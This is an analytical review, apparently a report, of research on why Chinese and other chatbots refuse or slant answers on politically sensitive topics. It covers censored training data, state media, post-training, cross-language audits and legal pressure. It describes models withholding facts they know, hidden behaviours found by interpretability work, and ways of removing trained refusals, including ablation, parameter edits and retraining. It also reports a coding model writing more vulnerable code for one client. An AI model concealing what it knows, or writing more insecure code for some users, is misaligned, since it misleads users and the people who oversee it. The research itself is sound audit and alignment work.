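A rise in refusals around the time a law passes would not prove that the law caused it. GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent in the week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills, but the increase came from only two pages. OpenAI announced no change of policy, and the researchers who reported the increase could only speculate about its cause.

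Finally, a triple difference is still limited by the small number of developers. With four Chinese companies and four others, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, however many questions the auditor asks, and successive model versions from one company are not independent.

No published audit of Chinese models appears to have carried out the full design.

### Comparing domestic and international versions

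When a company runs one version of a chatbot in mainland China and another abroad, an auditor can compare the two without relying on dates. The developer is the same and the training text may be too, but the Chinese rules for public services apply only to the domestic version. The auditor would ask both versions the same sensitive and less-sensitive questions on the same day and check whether the domestic version was stricter mainly on the sensitive ones.

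*One App, Two Systems*, a 2016 study cited by Ablove and colleagues, is a precedent from social media. It examines how WeChat applies one censorship policy in China and another internationally. Chatbots are harder to test this way because many Chinese services accept only mainland phone numbers, which are tied to identity cards. Connecting from another country is no substitute, because the auditor may reach the same version from everywhere.

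Colville and colleagues came close to such a test with Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking. They compared the downloadable model, hosted on Hugging Face, with the chatbot on Kimi's international website. The downloadable model kept close to official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The chatbot gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began an answer that drew on international sources, then replaced it with a refusal.

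Neither version was the domestic service, so the comparison does not measure the effect of Chinese law. The website could also search the internet and had additional training, either of which might explain its more balanced answers. But the result shows that an international product can answer more openly than the underlying weights and still have a filter that blocks some answers.

The same researchers compared two generations of Qwen. The small Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, while a newer, larger Qwen3 model refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Both came out after the Interim Measures, and they differed in size as well as age, so this comparison also provides little evidence about whether the law caused the refusals.

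China Media Project found no apparent censorship in the international version of Manus, an AI agent from a company based in China, and suggested that the product was not yet successful enough to attract official pressure. Without the same test on a domestic version, auditors cannot measure a difference between the two. An agent can also run on another company's model, in which case its openness may reflect that company's choices.

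Comparing even a proper pair would miss any constraint that both versions share. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored answers when they ran it without DeepSeek's filters. If a company trains one model to satisfy Chinese regulators and then sells it everywhere, the comparison will show no difference even if the law caused every refusal. It would capture only the extra restrictions that the company adds at home. It could also overstate the law's effect, because a company may adapt its home version to local customers, or connect it to a different search engine, for commercial reasons.

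An auditor could hold the developer constant by comparing a foreign company's AI services inside and outside China. Apple and Samsung are candidates because both have filed AI services for phones in China and sell phones elsewhere. The comparison would be informative only if the company used the same underlying model in both markets. If it used a Chinese partner's model in China, the auditor would be comparing different developers' models.

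## How much censored and state-written training text explains

Censorship and propaganda both shape the Chinese web pages that models learn from. They can shift the balance of opinion equally but leave different amounts of information. Suppose that without either, the Chinese web would have held 1,000 documents about a protest, 600 critical of the government and 400 official. If censors delete 500 of the critical ones, official accounts make up 80 percent of what remains (400/500). If the state instead publishes 2,000 more official documents, they also make up 80 percent (2,400/3,000), but all 600 critical documents survive. A model trained on either collection would probably lean towards the official account. After propaganda alone, it could still have learned the facts in the critical documents and might give them when pressed, but after heavy deletion it might never have seen them.

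### Two encyclopedias

In an early demonstration, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared software trained on Baidu Baike with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike follows mainland law. Its contributors must register under their real names, the site reviews edits before publishing them, and the more sensitive pages need citations from state media (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, 2025). China blocks Wikipedia, whose Chinese-language volunteers have rejected proposals to accept censorship in exchange for access.

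The software produced word embeddings, an older technique than chatbots. It gives each word a list of numbers, so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can then check whether a word such as "democracy" lies closer to favourable or unfavourable adjectives, using a score such as

association = average similarity to positive adjectives − average similarity to negative adjectives

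Embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias had very different associations for concepts that the Party censors. The choice of encyclopedia also affected how software built on the embeddings classified news headlines.

Software can therefore pick up a political slant from text without anyone intending it. But the encyclopedias differ in their contributors and styles, and Yang and Roberts acknowledged that they could not isolate the effect of censorship. Their comparison also combines the effects of missing text and state-written text, since Baidu Baike lacks pages on some dissidents and relies on state media for other subjects. The study used embeddings, which cannot refuse a question, so it provides no direct evidence about refusals.

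### State media in the training data

Yang and Roberts later worked on the study by Waight and colleagues, which concentrates on what states add. It consists of six studies, only one of which changed a model's training text:

| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open training dataset for state media text | Description of a dataset |
| 2 | Asked commercial models to complete state media phrases | Indirect evidence of what the models had read |
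| 3 | Trained Llama 2 further on state media | Experiment on training text |
| 4 and 5 | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Experiment on the language of the question |
| 6 | Compared the effect of language across 37 countries | Correlation |

Researchers searched CulturaX, a large collection of web text, for five-word sequences that matched Chinese state media, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*. They took the sequences from 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government-written scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Chinese Communist Party. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24 percent.

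The matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, which implies that CulturaX has only about 76,000 of those documents. The ratio is high partly because the dataset contains so little of Wikipedia. A developer could also add Wikipedia to the training data separately.

A match does not show who published the page. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes official phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who excluded only the state media's own sites would therefore miss much of that phrasing. Some matching pages may quote official text to criticise it.

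CulturaX shows what developers could have used, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data. The team therefore gave five of their models the first half of 2,000 phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from general web text. *Memorization Evidence*, the project's page on this test, explains that a phrase counted as memorised if

(character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed) / (length of the expected ending) < 0.4

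This allows up to seven errors in a 20-character ending. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for general web text. This wording was probably in their training data, though not necessarily from official sites, because foreign reporters and critics also quote Party slogans.

When the team repeated the test in 2026, newer models completed more of the phrases. However, the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and kept the older models' original answers, so some of the increase may come from that instruction.

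### Training Llama 2 on state media

The third study provides the best evidence that training on state media can slant a model's answers. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, the researchers chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They then trained it further on state-scripted news and compared its answers with those of the original model.

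After retraining on only 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model to Chinese prompts nearly 80 percent of the time. The rate would be about 50 percent if the two models were equally slanted. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. After retraining on 64,000 documents, the model called China a democratic country and invoked "people's democracy".

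Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect, so additional Chinese text alone does not explain the whole change. The slant also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers moved in Beijing's favour, not how far they moved. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* also warns that recently added documents tend to influence a model more. The researchers added the state media at the end of training and in concentrated form, while a commercial developer would mix it with far more text from elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that state media can slant a model, but not how much of a commercial model's slant it explains. It also does not test what happens when censors delete text.

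### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from state media, Waight and colleagues expected them to describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. They did:

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The judges were language models, but nine people who rated answers without knowing the original language also found the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The pattern held for questions that real users had asked chatbots.

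Because the researchers controlled the language of the question, this is good evidence that language changes the answer, but weaker evidence that state media is the reason. A model might predict that someone writing in Chinese wants to hear good things about China. That would not readily explain why the gap also appeared in questions about Russia and North Korea. A tone in Chinese that is generally more positive towards governments could explain the gap for all three countries.

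The original study also sent refusals to the judges, who usually preferred a substantive answer. A model that refused in English but answered in Chinese could therefore look more pro-China in Chinese. *Model Audit*, the 2026 repeat, excluded every question that a model had refused in either language. All nine newer models still gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so refusals do not account for the gap. Because of these exclusions, the result is evidence about slant and provides little evidence about why models refuse.

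### Press freedom in 37 countries

*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a final study that applied the same comparison to 37 countries, each with at least 70 percent of the speakers of a particular language. The researchers used 6,051 prompts to compare answers in the local language with answers in English. The local-language answers tended to be more favourable to those in power in countries with less press freedom, while language made little difference where the press was freest.

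This result makes an explanation specific to China less likely, but it is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Models may have been trained on less text in Turkmen than in Norwegian, for instance, and give blander answers in Turkmen as a result. English-language text about a repressive government is also likely to be critical, so a local-language answer can more easily be the more favorable one. Either factor could produce part of the pattern without any state-written text.

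The correlation also appeared when the team reran the audit with newer models, again leaving out refusals. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. The remaining questions therefore differed between models.

### One language in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues avoided many translation problems by comparing questions written in Simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, with the same questions in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar stay the same, but a model may draw on different training text. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described concentration camps and genocide.

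The researchers tested seven Western models between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each model ten times to "tell me about" each of 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists, 500 political prisoners, 65 other sensitive subjects and 491 ordinary nouns, which served as controls. They also asked in English for answers in each script. They then looked for differences in four things:

- how often the model refused
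- how much positive or negative sentiment its answers contained
- how often a classifier labelled the answers as resembling censored text
- how closely word embeddings trained on the answers linked the subjects to positive and negative adjectives

The paper reports evidence of "censorship bias" in every model, but a model needed only one significant difference across eight tests (four measures, each with two ways of asking) to qualify. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, a model would still have a 34 percent chance of qualifying (1 − 0.95⁸).

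Chance cannot explain the results as a whole. Leaving refusals aside, 20 of the 42 tests found a significant difference in the expected direction, compared with about two expected by chance. The evidence for individual models is less consistent. When the questions were in Chinese, any significant difference for Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also appeared with the ordinary nouns. When the researchers asked in English for answers in Chinese, both models showed a significant difference that did not appear with those nouns.

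The measures are also imperfect. Ahmed and colleagues treated less opinionated answers in Simplified characters as a sign of censorship, but a neutral answer can also be a fair one. They trained the classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91 percent of a separate set of articles from state media and the *New York Times*, but its labels may reflect mainland style as well as censorship. It also labelled many of Claude's answers in Traditional characters as censored and almost none of those in Simplified, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

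When asked questions in Chinese, the seven models together refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850 times), which also did not fit the expected pattern. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more in Simplified. The researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, so some of their positive results are for models that refused less in Simplified. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, which suggests that ordinary safety training has different effects in the two scripts.

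### What a language comparison can identify

A developer's region affects its training text and its moderation policies together, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out. Asking one model the same question in two languages holds the developer and the model fixed. If T is the effect of the training text that a language draws on and P is the effect of post-training in that language, the gap is roughly

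gap = (T in Chinese − T in English) + (P in Chinese − P in English)

Any slant that is equally strong in both languages cancels out of the gap between them. The gap measures the effect of training text alone only if post-training has the same effect in both languages. That assumption is doubtful for refusals, because a developer may train a model on many more examples of refusals in one language than in another. Ahmed and colleagues found that refusals can differ even between two scripts of the same language.

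The cancellation can hide a strong slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English only 59 percent of the time, but its English answers were already strongly pro-China and described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

To detect this, *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language and ranks them with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise contests. If two models have strengths a and b, the judge finds the first one's answer more favourable with probability a / (a + b). DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, so the judge would choose its answer over an average model's about 98 percent of the time (40/41). This is a large slant, but the models also come from different developers, so the comparison cannot show that training text caused it.

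For refusals, language mattered less than developer origin in the tests by Pan and Xu, which counts against Chinese text as the main cause.

### A test with moral dilemmas

A study of moral judgements offers a way to check whether training text alone explains a language gap. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked models to rate how acceptable various actions are from 1 to 5. Some scenarios depended on how well institutions work, such as bribing officials, evading taxes, whistleblowing and civil disobedience. Control scenarios concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

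In an exploratory part of the study, Powdthavee compared DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The difference is the probability that a randomly chosen Western rating is higher than one from DeepSeek, minus the probability of the reverse:

| Scenarios | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 0.158 | DeepSeek was stricter |
| Private, in Mandarin | −0.057 | No clear difference |
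| Institutional, in English | 0.046 | No clear difference |

Without ties, 0.158 would mean the Western rating was higher in about 58 percent of pairs. If all the models had learned the same attitudes from the same Chinese text, DeepSeek should not have differed from the others specifically on institutional questions in Mandarin. Powdthavee suggests that politically motivated moderation explains the difference. This fits the idea that post-training can vary by language, but DeepSeek may also have trained on a different selection of Chinese text.

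The evidence is also thin. The comparison included only one Chinese model, and its 600 ratings came from 30 scenarios, so they are not 600 independent observations. Disapproving of bribery or tax evasion is also quite different from refusing to discuss Tiananmen.

The rest of the study suggests that post-training can limit the influence of training text. Across nine languages, answers varied less when a scenario explicitly described an institution's failure than when it was ambiguous, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the ambiguous scenarios, answers tended to differ more between languages whose countries have less similar institutions, but only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese. He attributes the Chinese exception partly to training that pulls answers in Mandarin towards Western values. He decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the data, so this remains a hypothesis.

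### Slant, missing facts and stock refusals

Training text is a good explanation for slant, including in American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not build their models to satisfy Chinese regulators, yet those models describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese. State media text is common enough in web data to have contributed, and the Llama experiment shows that it can make answers more favourable. Censors' deletions can also explain why a model has little information about an obscure dissident or a local protest, though none of these studies measured the size of that effect.

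Stock refusals about famous events are harder to explain by censored or state-written training text. Text from ordinary web pages contains few examples of a chatbot apologising and changing the subject, unless the developer has added answers collected from another chatbot. American models are presumably trained on much of the same Chinese web text, but they rarely refused Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Some Chinese models can also give correct accounts of events that they usually refuse to discuss or describe falsely, so missing text cannot be the whole reason.

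China's legal limit of 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content in a data source can itself cause part of the data effect. In the protest example, deletion left 100 critical documents and 400 official ones on the public web. An American developer could train on all 500. If a Chinese developer had to exclude sources containing 90 of the critical documents, the official share of its data would rise from 80 to 98 percent (400/410). The developer would lack those 90 documents because of the limit, whereas the 500 that censors deleted are missing for both developers.

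An American model's answers in Chinese can help estimate the influence of the public web, but not the additional effect of filtering by Chinese developers. Measuring that effect would require the developers' training data or a record of the sources they excluded.

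## How much later training explains

A model that leaves out the Tiananmen massacre may never have learned about it, or its developer may have trained it not to mention what it learned. An auditor can't tell which from the omission alone, so the omission doesn't establish that Alibaba's Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square", as CBS News put it in October 2026. The most direct test is to try to get the missing facts out of the model without supplying them.

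### Recovering the facts a model withholds

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 for the test. To decide what a good answer should contain, they collected more than 1,500 facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an American model of similar ability, and checked them with Google's Gemini. They counted a fact as recovered if a Qwen3 model's ten answers to a question stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

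The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 percent of the facts when asked normally. That rose to 73 percent after the researchers trained it further on examples of general honesty. None of the examples were about the sensitive subjects, so they could not have taught the model what happened in Beijing in 1989. The facts must already have been in its parameters. They did not come from a Western model either, because the training generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples.

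Other methods worked without retraining. The researchers could ask the sensitive question after a series of factual questions with correct answers, or have the model continue a piece of text instead of replying as a chatbot. Both methods also made much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba considerably more accurate, though no method eliminated false answers.

For these questions, ignorance explains less than half of what the smaller model left out. The 73 percent figure does not generalize to all sensitive questions, because the researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. The missing 27 percent is also ambiguous, because ten attempts can miss a fact that the model rarely states.

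A model that has learned both a critical and an official account may give the official one more often simply because it was more common in the training text, so withholding alone does not show that post-training is the cause. But two results suggest that post-training contributes. The models were more truthful when they were not replying as a chatbot, and post-training mainly shapes chatbot replies. This result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the text that the models had to continue also called for an unbiased account. Further training on ordinary chat answers also made the models more truthful, perhaps because it partly undid what the developer had taught them.

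### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for withheld content in the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have suppressed. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 9/11 attacks.

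Only 12 of the 646 topics produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, or 11 percent, R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. The comparison topics produced no such cases.

R1 could therefore write about a subject in its reasoning and then avoid it in its answer, which rules out a failure to recognise the subject. This is weaker evidence that R1 had the facts, because the user's question already contained the words that Qiu and colleagues searched for. They also could not tell whether DeepSeek applied a filter between the reasoning and the answer.

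In a second comparison, they gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. V3's replies contained words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" more often than R1's answers. But V3 received the reasoning as a new request and may sometimes have reviewed it as a piece of writing. That would explain why "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the words R1 had supposedly suppressed.

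### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Some developers publish a base model, which has been through pretraining only, alongside the finished chatbot. If the base model gives facts that the chatbot withholds, post-training is the likely reason. If the base model already gives the official account, the explanation lies in the pretraining text. Less-sensitive topics show how much post-training changes the answers in general. In this invented example, the percentages are answers that withhold or falsify the facts:

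| Topics | Base model | After post-training | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10% | 60% | +50 |
| Less-sensitive | 5% | 12% | +7 |

Post-training would account for 43 points (50 − 7) of the withholding on sensitive topics.

The comparison fails if the base model already behaves like a chatbot. Some developers mix sample questions and answers into pretraining, and web pages now contain a lot of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of recent base models like Llama and Mistral, and uses an older OpenAI model as a cleaner example. Suppose that refusals copied from chatbots had raised the base model's rate on sensitive topics from 10 to 40 percent. The same calculation would then attribute only 13 points to post-training, and the other 30 would look like the effect of ordinary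 web text.

The base model and the chatbot also need to be tested with the same form of question. Base models continue text and are poor at conversation, so an auditor might give the base model a passage to complete but ask the chatbot a direct question. Casademunt and colleagues found that even a censored chatbot can answer more truthfully when it, too, is given a passage to complete.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared the base and chatbot versions of Qwen2.5-7B without reading their answers. They trained a copy of the base model to reproduce the chatbot's internal activity on thousands of ordinary requests. They then tested the copy on 518 groups of new requests and found that it differed most from the chatbot on politically sensitive Chinese topics. When they did the same with Meta's Llama 2, the difference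 on those topics was below average.

This is good evidence that Qwen's post-training did something unusual with Chinese politics. The signal was much weaker than for hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, and it was weaker still for an early DeepSeek model. One appendix calls Qwen's behaviour deliberate, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim in the limitations section, that the comparison cannot show intent.

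Post-training can also suppress political content without any Chinese involvement. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) identified five internal features in a base model that responded to political content, including text about abortion and Planned Parenthood. In the post-trained version, all five were inactive on all 84 test prompts. Auditors therefore need a control such as Llama before they can treat a difference between a base model and its chatbot on political topics as evidence about China.

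### Adjusting a model's internal features

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see how this affects its answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) trained software on 100 million pairs of internal states from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The software broke each state into features, which are recurring patterns that tend to correspond to a subject or a manner of speaking, and singled out those that only one model seemed to use.

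One of Qwen's features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, adjusting the feature shifted Qwen's answers towards or away from Party positions, but the equivalent adjustment had almost no effect on Llama. The feature turned up every time the researchers repeated the search with different settings.

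They found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built that model from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the second result does not show that the two companies produced the feature independently.

The feature's existence also does not show that a law put it there. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about its origin. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. No law requires Meta to train that into its models, so ordinary text or a developer's choices can evidently produce a national slant with its own internal feature.

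Cruder adjustments can mislead an auditor. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed from four models the pattern of activity that distinguished politically sensitive prompts from matched ordinary ones. The refusals stopped, but Qwen3-8B began to substitute other events, such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and only 1 percent of its answers were accurate. The removal probably damaged its access to the facts, since the same model gave a more truthful answer in the experiment with the Party feature. An auditor who saw only the answers from Frank's experiment might conclude that the model had never learned about Tiananmen.

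In the other three models, two from Chinese developers and one from Microsoft, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Frank describes this as removing censorship cleanly, which overstates a gain of two answers.

### Retrained and edited versions

If a little retraining makes a censored model answer openly, the restriction was probably not fundamental to how the model works. Lin reaches roughly this conclusion about R1, whose retrained and edited versions refuse fewer political questions but keep most of its reasoning ability.

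How much a retrained model can show about the original depends on the retraining data. Lin describes versions of R1 that developers retrained on factual answers to questions the original suppressed. A good answer from such a model may contain a fact the original withheld or one added by retraining. R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version, is therefore limited evidence about R1. Perplexity also had a commercial reason to present the model as free of censorship.

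In October 2026 two companies published analyses of newer Qwen models together with modified versions of their own. The news site anoni.net describes both in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026):

| Company | Original model | Test | Censored before | Censored after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
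| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | The company's own 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

The "before" figures are not comparable with each other, because the questions and the scoring differ. Hirundo also counted bias and propaganda.

Interpretic edited the parameters directly. This adds no facts, so it should be better evidence of withheld knowledge than retraining on correct answers. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and under its scoring an answer about Pearl Harbor might well have passed as uncensored. Interpretic has published no paper or code and does not name the model it used for scoring. Hirundo, which sells evaluation and repair of open-weight models, used extra training meant to make the model forget a behaviour. When anoni.net published its report in early November, it had found no outside replication of either result and no response from the Qwen team.

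Hirundo also reported an effect that no Chinese rule requires. When Qwen3-Coder wrote web applications for a US defence contractor, 70 percent were open to attack, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese defence contractor. Hirundo acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone intended this. It tested one model on one task, chosen from 11 because the gap was clearest there, so the figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

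### Why developers might train alike

The evidence for Qwen points fairly clearly to post-training as a large part of the reason for false answers and refusals about famous events. It says much less about why Alibaba trained the model that way. Liu and colleagues likewise do not claim to know which stage of development produced the refusals they measured. Several explanations do not require each company to have responded to the law itself:

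| Explanation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Copying another model's outputs | Shared mistakes or odd wording that appear in the second model only after the first one's release |
| Shared safety datasets | Refusals of the same obscure questions, which change when a company switches datasets |
| General caution | Similar refusals about other countries, and more refusals as the wording gets harsher |
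| Customer demand | The same restrictions in products for Chinese customers that the rules exempt |

**Copying** is easy to demonstrate in a laboratory. Naseh and colleagues used a handful of R1's answers to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan. Casademunt and colleagues found that ordinary chat questions made their Qwen models more truthful when paired with the dataset's standard answers, but less truthful when paired with DeepSeek's answers. The questions were not about Chinese politics, so a model might still pick up some of the effect even if its developer filtered out political topics before copying. But they seem to have made this comparison on only their ten tuning questions, so it needs repeating.

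Training a model on a restricted model's answers can also fail to carry over much of the restriction. The same study excluded a Llama model trained on R1's outputs because it stated falsehoods far less often than R1. A company's choice of base model may matter as much as which model's answers it copies.

Frank's comparison of Qwen3-8B with Zhipu's GLM-4-9B does not rule out copying. The two models' internal patterns for sensitive topics had almost nothing in common, and removing Qwen's pattern from GLM left its refusals nearly unchanged, at four out of 48 instead of five. But models trained separately encode the same idea in different ways, so two companies could train on an identical list of refusals and still end up with unrelated patterns. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up to Frank's study, notes that a simple classifier can detect political sensitivity inside all four models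 it discusses, but the models do not share an internal code for it. A fair test for copying would first need a translation between the models, such as the one Jiralerspong and Bricken's software learns.

**Shared datasets** would be hard to separate from the law as an explanation, even with full access to company records. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a report that the Chinese regulator expects companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. That is at least ten times the minimum in the published standard. Compiling so many prompts is expensive, so companies have a reason to buy or share them. If they do, their models' refusals would match because of a shared dataset that the companies wanted because of the law.

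**General caution** has the most evidence against it. Frank paired questions about China with similar ones about other places, for example matching Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. The Chinese models discussed the foreign events neutrally. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only the more provocative wordings about China, whereas the Chinese models that refused a topic tended to refuse even neutral questions about it.

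The internal evidence also suggests that political refusals are not a by-product of safety training. After the pattern for harmful requests was removed from Qwen3-8B, 35 percent of the answers were still refusals and 23 percent were still evasive. In Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, the patterns for harmful and political requests did overlap, but only when Frank used a narrow set of political prompts, so that model remains a possible exception.

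**Customer demand** is the least studied of the four. Companies may use an internal assistant that is exempt from the public rules, and an auditor could compare it with the same developer's public chatbot. If Chinese customers want political caution for its own sake, the exempt assistant should be just as restricted. Demand cannot require much uniformity, because two developers that sell to the same public under the same law have released models that answer very differently. When Frank asked about sensitive subjects in Chinese, reviewers found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and in none of GLM-4-9B's, 88 percent of which were accurate.

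Ball and Hackemann point out that a foreign company that sells in China may also apply Chinese rules everywhere to avoid the cost of separate versions. This might be worth checking at Amazon, whose Nova was the only Western model with a large China-specific effect (38 percentage points) when Frank tested models through an online service. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed almost none. Frank suggests Nova's training data as the reason, but with only 32 pairs of questions and no test of the other explanations, it is too early to choose between them.

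### Does alignment research help censors?

The methods that make Qwen avoid discussing Tiananmen are much the same as those that make other models refuse to explain bomb-making, and they don't determine whose values a model will follow. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, are therefore unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

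Of the ways to control a model's output, filtering the pretraining data changes the model most fundamentally, but only a well-funded developer can do it. Post-training is cheaper and its effects last, though others can partly undo them. System prompts and filters are the cheapest and easiest to change. Companies as well as governments can misuse these tools. After Elon Musk objected to answers from Grok, his own company's chatbot, the political slant of its answers shifted, apparently because of a new system prompt. Better methods would make each kind of control more precise and harder to get around.

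Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue, because models without safeguards also do serious harm. They ask for disclosure to independent auditors, tests of political suppression that cover more countries, competition between developers, and more openness from researchers about misuse.

The hardest reply to answer, which they raise themselves, is that governments do not need alignment research to censor AI. A state can ban a model outright, as China has done with Western ones, and a company can block words with a filter that does not rely on recent research. If so, better alignment methods may add little to the censorship that would happen anyway.

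This is persuasive for refusals but less so for reframing, since neither a ban nor a list of keywords can make a chatbot give a fluent official account of events in Xinjiang. That takes training, or at least detailed instructions to a model that can follow them. Improvements in robustness also matter, because the methods that recovered 73 percent of the facts from Qwen exploit weaknesses that alignment researchers are trying to remove from all models. But alignment research also produced those methods. Casademunt and colleagues developed their tests in a training programme for alignment researchers, and chose censored Chinese models as a realistic way to study how any AI system conceals what it has learned.

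## Refusals linked to the laws of other countries

If legal pressure explains much of how Chinese models behave, models built under other restrictive governments should also avoid what those governments punish, and models built where no such law applies should be more willing to answer. Russian models broadly fit the first prediction, but several American models do not fit the second.

### Russian models on political figures

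For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues at Ghent University sent 14 models the request "Tell me about" followed by one of 2,371 names of politicians, activists, diplomats and similar figures. They wrote the requests in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. Seven of the models were American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli.

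Across all models, 3.3 percent of about 156,000 answers were refusals. GigaChat, from the state-controlled Russian bank Sberbank, refused 33.5 percent of requests in Russian and 7.5 percent in English. YandexGPT, from the Russian search company Yandex, refused 27 percent in Russian and 11.6 percent in English. No other model refused more than 3.4 percent of requests in Russian.

Higher refusal rates in Russian suggest that the companies restrict their models mainly for a domestic audience. However, YandexGPT also refused 26 percent of requests in Spanish, which pressure from the Russian authorities does not readily explain.

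The researchers also sorted refusals by where the political figure was born:

| Born in | GigaChat | YandexGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini, with default filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 38.1% | 30.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| China | 15.8% | 21.1% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| United States | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Africa | 28.8% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

All four models refused most often about people from their developer's own country. Nearly all of Google Gemini's refusals about Americans were errors from its safety filter. No American law required Google to block those questions, so a company can avoid domestic politics for its own reasons. The Russian models also refused more than a quarter of requests about people born in Africa. They seem to avoid politicians in general, although YandexGPT, a small model, may have refused some requests because it lacked the knowledge to answer.

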